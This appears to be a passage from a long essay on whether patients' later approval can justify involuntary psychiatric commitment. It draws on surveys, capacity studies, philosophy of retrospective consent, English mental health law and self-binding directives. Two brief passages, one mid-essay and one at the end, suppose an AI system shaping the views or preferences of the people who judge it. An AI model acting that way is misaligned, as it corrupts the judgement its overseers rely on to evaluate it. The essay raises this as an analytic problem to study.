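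The number of studies reporting good experiences is just as hard to convert into a share of patients. In the large surveys, between 40 and 63 per cent of patients thought their admission had been right. If that many had also described something good about it, almost every study of 19 people should have included at least one such patient, but more than 120 of the 291 studies reported none. Researchers who set out to study coercion may ask less about what went well, or leave it out of the article. Many patients who approve of their admission may also not consider any part of the coercion a good experience, as the South African figures suggest.

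For the same reason, the comparison over time is a weak test of Stone's theory. If the share of patients with a bad experience fell by half after discharge, from 80 per cent to 40, practically every study would still include at least one such patient, and the count of studies reporting bad experiences would not change. The count for positive experiences had more room to rise, but only 20 sets of interviews about involuntary admission took place during the stay, so one more or one fewer positive set would shift the result by five percentage points. The patients interviewed during the stay were also different people from those interviewed after discharge. Gardner's team interviewed the same patients twice, which makes their smaller study much better evidence on whether individuals change their minds.

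### The patients who are grateful

Even so, some patients are grateful, and critics of commitment have to take their reasons as seriously as the complaints. One patient in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* (2025) liked the locked door. The patient said the hospital may have meant it to protect society from the patients, but "it felt like I was being protected from the society". That is a large benefit for somebody who has spent weeks terrified of other people, and an open ward might not have provided it.

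*Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia* (2020) brings together more accounts of this kind. Patients said that compulsion had made them take tablets they needed but did not want, or had kept them from suicide. Some had asked to be placed under a supervision order. One said of their treatment, "It showed somebody cared." This remark comes closest to full gratitude because it recognises other people's good intentions as well as the treatment's results. The Danish patients could not see such intentions in their own admissions.

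*Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (2026) reports that many young people who recover from anorexia say they appreciate treatment they had fought against, if they understand that it was meant to keep them alive. Good relationships with their carers and the treatment team make this more likely. The review adds that later gratitude is not usually accepted as a reason for paternalism in medicine, although some writers think anorexia is an exception.

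Adults who have been ill for much longer are less enthusiastic than the younger patients. Many of the patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) acknowledged that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, especially to get them eating again, but viewed it negatively overall. They felt much the same about voluntary stays, so force cannot fully explain their view. The younger patients may be more positive because it is easier to be thankful for a treatment that ended the illness than for one that helped you get through another year of it.

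Some patients' gratitude rests partly on what other people have told them. Another person in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* had been too confused to stay at home and thought it "fantastic that one is helped like this". They were also convinced that the admission could not have gone any differently, explaining, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" The gratitude sounds sincere, but the belief that there was no other way seems to have come largely from other people.

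## Can treatment produce the approval that is used to justify it?

Treatment can produce approval, because it can change the person who later judges it. Suppose a strict school teaches its pupils that strictness is good for them, then asks them whether schools should be strict. Most will probably say yes, but their answers are mainly evidence that the lessons worked. The same objection applies to the thank-you theory. If the hospital changed Ruth's mind about being there, her approval in June may be evidence only of that change. The objection would also apply to an AI system that shaped the views of the people evaluating it.

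Retrospective approval is induced when a person approves of an act because the act changed their standards or beliefs. Brainwashing can do this, but so can ordinary treatment. Medication ended Ruth's delusion about her landlord, and without it she might still think the hospital was wrong to hold her. Her approval is therefore induced, yet nothing seems to be wrong with it. Trying on glasses can likewise convince a man that he needed them. To discredit Ruth's approval, a critic has to show that the treatment produced it in a way that makes it a poor guide to whether the commitment was right.

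### How Ruth could come to say yes

When Ruth tells a researcher in June that the admission was right, she may simply have recovered her judgement. Her values are the same as before, but she now sees that the food was safe.

Or her values may have changed. Perhaps she used to value her independence, but after weeks on a ward where the staff were warmer to cooperative patients, she has come to like being looked after. Her freedom now matters less to her, though she isn't mistaken about any fact.

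Because Ruth can't undo her commitment, she may also have stopped wishing it had never happened. It is easier to live with a hospital stay you believe saved your life than with one you think you never needed. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit what they can have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

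Forgetting can make later approval easier. Peter Gardner, a philosopher of education, worried that adults forget the unpleasant parts of their schooldays, and that some come to think children's suffering hardly matters, including their own. Chwang replies that people also view the future too favourably, as when they agree to something without thinking about its drawbacks, and nobody concludes that consent given beforehand is worthless. This is a fair defence of later consent in principle, but a researcher who uses patients' memories as evidence still needs to know how often those memories leave out the worst days.

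Finally, Ruth may be pretending to approve without having changed her mind. *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* describes why a patient might do this. Many of the London patients interviewed for it found ward rounds intimidating, because several professionals assessed them at once and might decide there and then whether they could go home. The interviews took place within days of admission, so they show why patients might pretend, but not how many still do months later. Probably few do, since approval in the European study rose as people went home.

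The four explanations predict different things about Ruth, apart from her answer:

| What happened to Ruth | What else we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| She recovered her judgement | She can explain the choice and its risks, and her reasons fit what she valued before she fell ill |
| Her values changed | She now accepts things that she objected to while well, such as doctors deciding for her |
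| She made peace with the past | She calls this admission right but would not choose the same treatment in another crisis |
| She said what would get her home | Her answer changes once she has left and talks to someone with no link to the hospital |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. Ruth might recover her judgement and also remember the ward as kinder than it was. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what she valued before her illness, test her ability to decide, ask her about the next crisis as well as the last one, and interview her at home. The large surveys did none of the first three and only partly did the fourth, since many of their patients, but not all, had gone home by the time they answered.

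### Why insight scores can't settle it

Many researchers have measured insight instead. For *A mixed methods study examining perceptions by service-users of their involuntary admission* (2021), researchers interviewed 42 people three months after their involuntary status ended and scored their insight. Those with more insight tended to see both the admission and their diagnosis as beneficial, and they differed from the others in how compassionate they had found the staff. The researchers concluded that some negative views of coercion come from the illness, because psychosis can leave people unaware that they are ill.

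That may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because they partly measure agreement with the doctor. A woman who comes to accept a mistaken diagnosis will score higher for insight than one who correctly rejects it. The link with compassion could also run the other way, since you may be more willing to believe what a nurse tells you about your illness if she treats you kindly.

Some complaints were common among patients with high insight as well as those with low insight, so a hospital can't attribute them to unawareness of illness. The researchers thought the complaints reflected real faults in the service, including too little support other than medication.

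### Asking patients who had regained capacity

A better check is to test whether a patient can now make the treatment decision herself, and only then ask what she thinks of the doctors' decision. Gareth Owen of King's College London and his colleagues did this at the Maudsley Hospital in London. *Psychiatric News*, the newspaper of the American Psychiatric Association, reported that this was apparently the first study to ask patients for their views after they had regained decision-making capacity.

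Between February 2006 and June 2007, Owen's team followed 350 consecutive admissions to three general wards. They interviewed 200 of these patients soon after admission and found that 115 lacked the capacity to make the main decision about their treatment. For some patients this was whether to take medication, and for others whether to be in hospital. The team tried to see all 115 again after a month, or at discharge if that came sooner. They saw 94, because ten refused and 11 had left before anyone could interview them. At the second interview, the team tested capacity again and then asked whether doctors had made the right decisions on the patient's behalf.

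| | Regained capacity | Did not regain capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen again | 35 | 59 |
| Gave an answer | 35 | 49 |
| Said the decisions were right | 29 (83%) | 20 (41%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 66–93% | 27–56% |

Of the 35 patients who regained capacity, the hospital had detained 21 under the Mental Health Act and admitted the other 14 without using legal powers, so *Psychiatric News* oversimplified when it presented this as a study of patients whom doctors had medicated by force. The 21 detained patients matter most for Stone's theory. Nineteen of them agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it, and 17 agreed that the decisions had been the right ones. Because the group is so small, the true rate of agreement that the decisions were right could be anywhere from about 58 to 95 per cent.

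The best available reply to the circularity objection is that approval was twice as common among patients who could again understand and weigh the decision. If a month on a ward simply wore patients down until they agreed, it should have worn down the confused ones as well. Another explanation is that the patients who had regained this ability were also the ones whose treatment had worked, so they had more to approve of. Either way, their approval would be a response to something real.

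Even after regaining capacity, a patient may approve of her treatment for reasons that would worry a critic. Her values may have shifted on the ward, or she may have made peace with what happened, and she could still understand and weigh information. The patients were also still in hospital, or just leaving it, when they answered. Owen's team told them that the interview would not affect their care, but acknowledged that some might have expressed approval in the hope of going home sooner. Others might have disapproved partly because they found it hard to back down after weeks of arguing with the staff.

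The 83 per cent figure is also the wrong one for a doctor deciding whether to commit someone, because it applies only to patients who regain capacity, and nobody knows at admission who they will be. Owen's team saw 94 patients twice, and 29 of them (31 per cent) had both regained capacity and approved within a month. Some of the others may have done so later. Of the 84 who gave an answer, with or without capacity, 58 per cent approved, about the same as in the other surveys.

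### How independent is the capacity test?

The reply works only if the test of capacity doesn't reward agreement. Owen's team combined a clinical assessment with a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. The interviewer tells the patient about her illness, the possible treatments, and their risks and benefits, then judges whether she understands this information, appreciates it, can reason about it and can express a choice.

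The difficult part is appreciation, which roughly means recognising that the information applies to you. Suppose Ruth can explain what psychosis is and what the drugs do, but insists that she has never been psychotic. She may do badly on appreciation, and she is unlikely to say that the doctors were right. The test could therefore exclude some people who think clearly and object, which would raise the approval rate among those who pass.

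Among the patients who answered, 29 had not regained capacity and did not approve. If ten of them could in fact decide, and were judged to lack capacity only because they rejected the diagnosis, they would belong with the patients who had capacity. Approval in that group would then fall from 83 per cent to 64 per cent (29 of 45), which is still a majority but a much smaller one.

However, the overlap can't be close to complete. The test assesses only how a patient reaches a decision, so one who accepts that she is ill but refuses the drugs because of their side effects can pass. In Owen's results, six patients had capacity but did not say the decisions were right, and 20 said they were right but lacked capacity. The two measures therefore gave different results for 26 of the 84 patients, or nearly a third.

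The team also tested capacity before asking for the patient's opinion, so that the opinion would not influence the assessment. This probably helped less than they hoped, because an assessor who discusses treatment with a patient for half an hour is likely to learn what she thinks of it. A stricter study could have a second assessor, who knows nothing of the patient's history with the staff, judge her reasoning from a transcript. It could also allow a patient to pass the capacity test while disputing her diagnosis on sensible grounds, such as that her fears had faded before she took the first tablet.

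### When an act causes its own approval

Carter's theory of paternalism accepts consent given afterwards, but Carter saw that someone might manufacture that consent. As Phipps-Morgan (2012) explains in the undergraduate thesis *Autonomy and Paternalism*, Carter did not count later consent that the interference itself had caused. On this view, nobody may brainwash a person, distort her desires or beliefs, or keep relevant information from her to get her consent.

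Taken literally, the rule excludes Ruth's approval, because the commitment led to the medication that ended her delusion, and she approved as a result. A rule that excluded approval whenever treatment had worked would be useless, so Carter's examples are a better guide than the general wording. In all of them, someone corrupts the judgement of the person whose approval they want.

Withholding information is the most realistic of these in a hospital. The staff may truthfully tell Ruth that she was close to starving. If they don't mention that a nurse could have visited her at home every day, she may approve because she thinks there was no other way. The patient who was sure the admission could not have gone differently, because everyone said so, may have approved for the same kind of reason, and that approval could be unreliable even if no one lied.

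Chwang draws the line differently. He considers brainwashing illegitimate because it bypasses a person's reasoning, but a man pulled back from an unsafe bridge still uses his own reasoning to decide whether he minds. Chwang admits that he has not worked out exactly which causes of approval are acceptable, and antipsychotic drugs are a hard case. They act on Ruth's brain without persuading her of anything, so they bypass her reasoning as much as brainwashing does, but afterwards she can reason better than before.

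We should therefore ask whether the treatment left Ruth able to conclude in June that the commitment was wrong, if the facts had pointed that way, rather than how the treatment worked. A brainwashed person could not have reached that conclusion. Six patients in Owen's study regained capacity and still did not approve, which suggests that treatment had left patients able to disagree, at least at the Maudsley.

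Chwang also suggests that when someone changes her mind after brainwashing, her earlier opinion should count for more. Ruth's illness affected what she thought in March, and the treatment may have affected what she thought in June. What she valued in January, before either, is therefore the best check on her later approval. Carter similarly told anyone predicting later consent to ask whether the act fits the person's permanent aims. But a man who has been ill since he was 16 may have no adult values from before his illness to compare. He is more like the children in Chwang's example of a religious cult, who grow up with their parents' values and never had a chance to object to them.

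In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that rights would protect us poorly if other people could act first and wait to see whether we consented. Rights would protect us even less if those people could also influence our answer while they waited.

### Being glad for good reasons

Approval can be a bad guide even when treatment has not damaged the patient's judgement. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) shows why in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. She was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. That looks sensible, but a girl of 14 could reason in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she will love the child and be glad she had him, when in fact she should wait until she is older.

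Harman imagines a drug that makes people harm themselves through terrible choices, yet feel happy about those choices and about having taken it. Their gladness is unreasonable, so it gives nobody a reason to take the drug. The same would apply to a patient so heavily sedated that he was content with everything. But the young mother is neither drugged nor deceived. She may reasonably be glad that she did not wait, even if she accepts that her life would have gone better if she had.

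Harman argues that what it is reasonable to want changes as our attachments change. Once the mother loves her son, it makes sense for her to prefer the world in which he exists. At 14 she has no son to love, so that preference wouldn't yet make sense for her. Harman therefore rejects the principle that we should already prefer whatever we expect to prefer later, even when the later preference will be reasonable and our grasp of facts and values will be no worse. A similar principle may well hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, while preferences have no such fixed aim.

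Similarly, suppose Ruth meets her future husband on the ward. Ten years later she is glad that the judge committed her, because otherwise they would never have met. Her gladness is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of whether the judge was right. Researchers who asked only whether she was glad it had happened would still count her answer in favour of commitment.

Another of Harman's examples is closer to life on a psychiatric ward. Someone who enjoys challenging authority, and doesn't mind being thought lazy, considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. The army would make him tougher and more respectful, and he would come to value those changes. Harman thinks his later approval is no reason to join, though she accepts that this is less obvious than in the case of the 14-year-old. A committed patient did not volunteer, but if he learns to defer to doctors, he is otherwise much like the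 recruit.

On Harman's view, reasoning from later gladness still works when the gladness is a sign that the choice was the best one. Ruth's approval is useful if she approves because she is alive, eating and no longer afraid.

### The Ruth whom nobody treated

Now suppose that in March the doctors had sent Ruth home instead. Her sister brings her food from her own kitchen every evening, Ruth eats it, and over the summer the fear fades. By the autumn she is well, and proud that she got through it without a hospital. We can set out what each Ruth would think, looking back with a clear mind:

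| | Her verdict on treatment | Her verdict on being left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, if doctors treat her | Right | Wrong |
| Ruth, if doctors leave her alone | Wrong | Right |

Ruth would later approve of whichever choice the doctors made, whether they committed her or left her alone. A rule that lets them do whatever she will later approve of therefore permits both. If the rule required it instead, they would have to do both, which is impossible. Either way, the doctors can't use her later approval to decide what to do.

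Harman argues that a choice can be a mistake even when you would be glad whichever way you chose. The 14-year-old would be glad either way, because she would love the child she had, but having a baby now would still be a mistake. Similarly, one of Ruth's two histories may contain four more months of terror than the other, so to choose between them we have to compare how the two lives go.

Not every patient would fit this table. Some (*a* of them) would approve of being committed and, if left alone, would wish that someone had stepped in. Others (*b*) would resent being committed and be glad to be left alone. A further *s* patients would approve of whatever happened to them, and the rest would regret it either way. Only the *a* patients clearly favour commitment, and only the *b* patients clearly favour being left alone.

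A survey of committed patients finds *a* + *s* who approve, where *a* is the number who clearly favour commitment and *s* is the number who would approve of whichever was done. If doctors had left the same patients alone, a survey would find *b* + *s* who approve, where *b* is the number who clearly oppose commitment. Subtracting the second total from the first removes *s* and leaves *a* − *b*. The familiar figure of 60 per cent approval therefore does not show whether more patients clearly favour commitment than clearly oppose it. If 60 in 100 would also have approved of being left alone, the two groups are equal. If only 20 would have, those in favour outnumber those against by 40.

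A patient's later approval may not be enough to justify treatment, even if she would have regretted going without it. Harman considers the principle that you should do something if you will reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. None of her examples refutes this principle, but she thinks they give us reason to doubt it. If Ruth is glad partly because of the people she met on the ward, her gladness is a poor reason to commit her, no matter how she would have felt if she had not been committed.

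A defender of commitment can object that the two Ruths differ more than the table shows. Without treatment, Ruth might still believe in June that her landlord was poisoning her, and her approval of being left alone would then rest on a false belief. In that case the treated Ruth is the better judge, and her approval should count for more. This reply is strong for patients who stay ill without treatment, but it fails for those who would have recovered anyway or would have accepted help a week later from someone they trusted.

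### The people nobody has asked

To find out how often the tie is real, researchers would have to interview people who came close to commitment but avoided it. Apparently nobody has done so. The surveys of retrospective approval, including Owen's, asked people who had already been admitted to a hospital. The North Carolina survey came closest because it included people the courts had released, but even they had spent days on a ward.

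Former patients can't fill this gap by saying what they think would have happened otherwise. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) discusses how parents may be unreliable witnesses on whether it is worth having children, because they think of how glad they are that their own children exist. Similarly, someone whose friends, job and view of herself all date from her recovery in hospital may find it hard to imagine a good life that began with the doctors sending her home.

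Researchers could hardly commit people at random, but chance already plays some part in who is committed. Two people with much the same symptoms may see different doctors on different nights, one quick to commit and the other reluctant. If the rota determines which doctor each person sees, researchers could compare everyone assessed by doctors who commit readily with everyone assessed by doctors who are more reluctant. A year later, they would check each person's capacity, using the same method in both groups, and then ask whether the doctors had done the right thing.

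Such a study would also have to count patients who died. Treffert's patient with anorexia, for example, died after a judge let her go home, so no interviewer could have asked her whether the judge was right. If researchers heard only from survivors, being left alone would look better than it was. Commitment would too, because researchers would also miss patients who died after it, including any who killed themselves soon after discharge. There is no way to know how either group would have answered.

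## What do law and clinical practice rely on instead of later thanks?

A judge deciding in March whether to commit Ruth can't know what she will think in June. The law therefore relies mostly on things that one person can assess in March and another can check: the risk of harm, the patient's capacity, her best interests, and whether anything less restrictive than detention would work. Countries combine these tests differently. *Coercive Measures in Psychiatry* (Chieze, Clavien and colleagues, 2021) reports that lack of capacity is one condition for overruling a patient in most countries, but some countries' laws on coercion don't mention it.

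### The new Act for England and Wales

The law in England and Wales is based mainly on risk. Parliament tightened it in the *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025), which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025. Under the new wording, doctors may detain a patient for treatment only if she has a mental disorder and all of these conditions hold:

- Serious harm "may be caused" to her health or safety, or to someone else's, unless she has treatment.
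- The nature, degree and likelihood of that harm make treatment necessary.
- Nobody can provide the treatment without detaining her.
- Appropriate treatment is available, with a reasonable prospect of relieving the disorder or stopping it from getting worse.

Ruth, who is barely eating, probably meets the first two conditions. The third depends on what help exists outside the hospital. If a nurse could visit every day and persuade her to take medication at home, the doctors would have no power to detain her for treatment. Antipsychotics would probably satisfy the fourth.

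None of the conditions concerns whether Ruth will later approve. The last one resembles Stone's requirement of effective treatment, but none matches his requirement that the patient's refusal be incompetent. A patient who understands her illness and has sensible reasons for refusing can therefore still be detained if the risk is high enough.

Like predicted gratitude, risk is a forecast. If Ruth eats normally after a month on the ward, nobody can prove that she would have starved at home. But her weight, blood tests and what she says about the food are evidence that a second person can examine in March. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) describes the new criteria as requiring clear evidence of a risk of serious harm. The words "may be caused" are looser, and much will depend on how tribunals read them. When a patient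 challenges her detention, a tribunal must apply the same conditions and release her if it isn't satisfied that they are met.

Very little of this is in force. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists a few sections that took effect on 18 February 2026, mostly about prisoners and about patients released from hospital under conditions. It gives no timetable for the rest. In *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), NHS Providers expects the changes to take eight to ten years, and Camden Council expects no substantial ones before 2027. For now, doctors use the Mental Health Act 1983, which lets them detain someone for treatment when necessary for the person's health or safety, or to protect others. The harm they fear doesn't have to be serious.

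### What the patient wants, and what she would want

Capacity matters more once the hospital wants to give a detained patient medication. Under the new Act, if she has capacity and refuses a drug, or lacks capacity but made a valid advance decision against it, an independent doctor must certify the treatment and there must be a "compelling reason" for it. Urgent treatment is an exception.

The Act defines a compelling reason narrowly. If Ruth refuses one drug but accepts another that is also appropriate, the hospital has no compelling reason to give her the first. It does have one if she refuses every appropriate drug. So a capable patient can choose between treatments, but she can't count on being able to refuse them all.

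Under the new rules, the clinician must also consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. If the patient lacks capacity, the clinician must consider what she would want if she had it. This requirement resembles the best-interests test that English law already uses for people who can't make a decision themselves. It is also the closest the Act comes to the thank-you theory, but it relies on hypothetical consent rather than a prediction that she will later approve.

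Ethical guidance offers a closer match to the thank-you theory. Richter (2024) reports in *Coercive Measures in Psychiatry Can Hardly Be Justified in Principle Any Longer* that, under the German Ethics Council's guidelines, the person must consent to the measure afterwards. When a doctor has to act, she can only predict whether the patient will consent.

Capacity is easier to check, though it is less objective than the law can make it sound. The law in England and Wales requires a patient to be able to use or weigh information, while the usual American definition requires appreciation and reasoning. Chieze and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious these are the same. A patient who disputes her diagnosis might therefore be found to have capacity in London but not in Boston.

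### Consent given in advance

An advance document can supply the patient's agreement, which risk and capacity do not. Ruth, for example, could have signed a psychiatric advance directive in January. A patient and her clinical team can also write a joint crisis plan together. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, the patient goes further and instructs clinicians to treat her even if she refuses at the time.

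The legal force of these documents varies. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that under Swiss law, doctors must follow a directive unless it breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. The exception for current wishes is awkward for a self-binding directive, which is meant to override what the patient currently says.

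The 2025 Act introduces "advance choice documents", in which a person with capacity records her decisions, wishes or feelings about a future admission or treatment. Health bodies will have to offer information and help with writing them, and to consider the particular benefit of doing so within 12 months of leaving hospital. But the document can't authorise detention by itself. If Ruth wrote, "Admit me as soon as I stop eating my sister's food," doctors would still have to show that she met all the ordinary conditions for detention.

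Suppose Ruth instead lives somewhere that recognises self-binding directives. In September, three months after she recovers, she drafts one with a peer worker, someone who has had a mental illness and is trained to support others. She writes that the first sign of relapse is that she stops eating her sister's cooking. She agrees to up to three weeks in a named hospital and to the drug that worked last time, but refuses another that made her restless.

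A psychiatrist then checks that she understands what she is agreeing to, including that staff may hold her down to inject her, and records that she has capacity. Copies go to her sister, her psychiatrist and her medical record so that the directive can be found even at night or on a weekend.

The following February, Ruth stops eating her sister's food, and her sister calls the psychiatrist. The sign isn't enough unless the psychiatrist also finds that Ruth now lacks capacity to decide about treatment, since she might simply have stopped liking the food.

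Ruth refuses to go and says she has torn up the directive. Normally a person's latest decision takes priority, but she wrote the directive for exactly this refusal, so the doctors admit her. Within days, an independent reviewer checks that the directive was valid, that Ruth lacked capacity, and that the hospital is keeping to the drug and the time limit she chose. In April, when she is well again, she decides whether to keep, change or cancel the directive. Her later opinion is useful here because she can use it to correct the instructions for next time.

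These steps include the safeguards that King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives* recommends for pilot projects: informed consent, a capacity assessment, help with drafting and independent review. Countries don't have to follow the steps exactly.

### Would patients want to bind themselves?

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to 20,134 people on its mailing list. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of people who said they had been clinically diagnosed with the disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression. Of the 932 who completed the survey, 719 (77 per cent) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 were unsure and 90 were against it.

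The better-known figure of 82 per cent comes from the 565 people who also gave a usable written reason. Only 31 per cent of unsure respondents gave one, compared with 64 per cent of supporters and 72 per cent of opponents, so 77 per cent is the better estimate of support among those surveyed. Support among everyone with bipolar disorder may still be very different, since fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed any version of the survey.

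The wording of the question is another weakness. It began with the claim that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, and described such a statement as a request to respect an advance care plan even if the person no longer agrees with the plan. It didn't mention detention or forced injections, so someone could have said yes while thinking of a plan to stay out of hospital.

The written reasons show that many supporters were thinking of treatment against their will. One person wrote, "I give mental health staff permission to section me if needed." Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 said that illness distorted their thinking. Another supporter, who often came out of an episode "extraordinarily grateful that I didn't take my own life", wanted to leave instructions for the next one because the suicidal thoughts would seem like true desires when they returned.

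A third of those who gave reasons had been detained at least once. Of these, 85 per cent supported self-binding, compared with about 80 per cent of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that being detained made people less likely to support it.

Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 considered their thinking when unwell still valid. One enjoyed being manic and said it moved their life on in ways that hospital could not, but expected psychiatrists to press for a directive covering mania anyway. Another feared committing themselves because their family was very controlling. A third wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." A voluntary scheme can accommodate all of them, as long as nobody makes signing a condition of discharge.

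### Do advance plans reduce commitment?

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging trial. The trial recruited 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. All had been committed within the past year and now had decision-making capacity. The team offered a randomly chosen half a peer worker's help writing a directive. Over the next 12 months, 27.0 per cent of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the others.

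That amounts to one fewer patient committed for about every eight offered help. The directives probably can't explain the whole reduction. Only 107 of the 196 patients in the group completed one, and only 29 used it in a crisis, where it was followed in 22 cases. Yet 26 fewer people were committed than in the comparison group. Talking to a peer worker or planning for a relapse may have helped some patients before any crisis.

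The trial also suggests that some patients who would otherwise have been admitted by force went into hospital voluntarily. All 79 patients admitted in the comparison group had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 admitted in the directive group had only voluntary admissions.

Joint crisis plans have a weaker record. An early trial found that they reduced compulsory admissions, but *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* notes that a larger trial could not replicate the result. The National Elf Service's *Joint crisis plans to prevent compulsory admissions* reports that the larger trial followed 569 patients for 18 months and found very little difference from usual care. When researchers pooled five trials of advance statements and crisis plans, published before the French one, the risk of compulsory admission was 25 per cent lower with a plan, with a plausible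 range of 7 to 39 per cent. If 40 in 100 patients would otherwise be committed, that reduction would mean ten fewer commitments.

These trials tested whether planning reduces the need for force, not whether patients do better when doctors use a directive to overrule them, so they support self-binding only indirectly.

### Advance consent and later thanks compared

| | Advance consent | Later thanks |
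|---|---|---|
| Does it exist when doctors use force? | Yes, if the person signed in time | No, doctors can only predict it |
| Can the treatment have produced it? | Not the treatment it authorises, though earlier treatment may have | Yes |
| Does it cover someone never ill before? | Hardly ever | Not at the time; doctors can only go by other patients |

Advance consent has the clearest advantage in timing, because the doctors who admit Ruth in February can already read what she agreed to, including its limits. A prediction that she will be thankful doesn't limit which drug they use or how long they keep her.

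The directive's advantage on the second point is smaller than it looks, because Ruth signed in September, after a commitment and a course of medication. If she learned on the ward to defer to doctors, her directive may reflect that deference. But she signed at home, months later, and could have cancelled it on any day while she was well. That gave her a better chance to notice and reject the hospital's influence than one interview at discharge would have.

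Advance consent is of little use for a first commitment. Few people plan for a psychosis they have never had, and Ruth would hardly have known what to write before her first episode. Doctors have to rely instead on risk, capacity and their best guess at what the patient would want.

### Can the well Ruth overrule the ill one?

People normally have the right to change their minds. If Ruth books an operation in September and refuses it in February, the surgeon can't hold her to the booking. An opponent of self-binding can ask why a psychiatric directive should be different, and why Ruth's decision in September should have any authority over her when she is being carried to the ambulance.

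The best reply is that the directive takes effect only when Ruth has lost the capacity to decide. Someone else must then decide for her, and her own instructions are a better guide than a stranger's estimate of her interests. The patient who books an operation and then cancels is different because she can still weigh the choice.

A more radical objection is that illness changes people so much that the later Ruth is, in the sense that matters, somebody else. Several supporters in the bipolar survey also said they became a different person when ill, but they took this as a reason to follow the directive. They still expected to be left with the debts, the injuries or the ruined marriage afterwards. According to *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, people with a stake in such directives in three European countries also had few worries that the past and present self might not be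 the same person. This doesn't settle the philosophical question, but anyone who thinks Ruth has become someone else in February must explain why the recovered Ruth should bear the consequences.

The reply is weakest early in a relapse, when treatment might do the most good but the patient may still have capacity. Some writers would let doctors enforce a directive even then. Gergel and colleagues point out that most respondents described a clear shift into distorted thinking, and that few worried about doctors acting too soon. But the survey had no question about when the shift happens, and one respondent recalled being unwell while still perfectly able to decide. It seems safer to wait until the patient has lost capacity, although some patients will then get worse while they can still legally refuse treatment, which is what they wrote the directive to prevent.

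### Two opponents and a UN convention

Dirk Richter wants to abolish coercion in psychiatry and Tilman Steinert doesn't. In *Can coercion in psychiatry be justified?*, they wrote down where they agreed and made each other answer every point of disagreement.

They agreed that some patients find coercion helpful in retrospect and others find it harmful. They also agreed that coercion always counts as a harm when doctors weigh an intervention, and that protecting other people is not in itself a primary medical task. In their shared view, the legal and ethical criteria for coercion should be the same in psychiatry as in the rest of medicine, and nobody has yet made a realistic proposal for where else to care for acutely suicidal people with severe mental illness.

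Stone expected good treatment to earn patients' gratitude. Richter holds that coercion is ethical only if the people concerned would have consented to it afterwards, and that it loses its legitimacy if most of them find it unhelpful. He turns the thank-you theory into an argument against coercion by treating the absence of gratitude as a reason to stop.

Steinert answers that patients who lack capacity can't properly assess the benefits and harms. That is true in March, but it doesn't explain why we should ignore their views in June. Many patients in Owen's study regained capacity within a month and could then give an informed opinion. Steinert's stronger point is that doctors have to judge each case on its circumstances, so the fact that most patients had a bad experience can't show that committing Ruth would be wrong.

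Richter's claim about the majority is also doubtful when applied to admission. His 2024 essay relies on reviews mostly of seclusion, restraint and other coercive measures, and on interview studies, which are poor evidence of how many patients hold a view. If later approval is the test, the European survey's 63 per cent approval rate supports commitment more than Richter allows, though the English figure of 40 per cent supports his claim.

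Steinert justifies coercion by the patient's incapacity and says doctors may never coerce a patient who can decide. Richter replies that capacity is a social judgement without a clear dividing line. Steinert accepts that it is partly a social judgement, but says much of the law depends on such judgements and doctors can assess capacity with reasonable certainty. His standard is stricter than English law, which allows patients who have capacity to be detained under both the 1983 Act and the new one.

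Abolitionists also cite the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The UN committee that monitors the treaty takes this to rule out overriding someone's choices because their decision-making is impaired, and has called for the complete abolition of involuntary treatment. On that reading, neither incapacity nor any later thanks can justify committing Ruth.

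Governments and courts have not generally accepted this. Germany's highest court rejected the argument that the convention requires abolition. Other UN treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, allow psychiatric coercion in some circumstances. Legal scholars call the conflict the "Geneva impasse". Richter and Steinert both concluded that human rights law is too inconsistent to settle their dispute.

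Self-binding directives are a hard case for the committee's position. Ordinary advance directives fit it well, and UN bodies have recognised them as a way to support people's own decisions. But if Ruth's refusal in February must always prevail, she cannot arrange in September for someone to overrule it. Gergel and colleagues argue that human rights advocates should take account of the many patients who want that option.

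## How do proposals for AI use people's later endorsement?

An AI system that learns what people want can also change what they want. Suppose a music service detects that a listener plays sad songs in the evening, so it offers him more of them. After a year, he may have a taste for sad songs that he wouldn't have developed otherwise. To judge whether the service gave him what he wanted, its engineers have to choose between his preferences when he signed up and his preferences now. Ruth's approval raised the same difficulty, because her treatment had changed her by the time she judged it.

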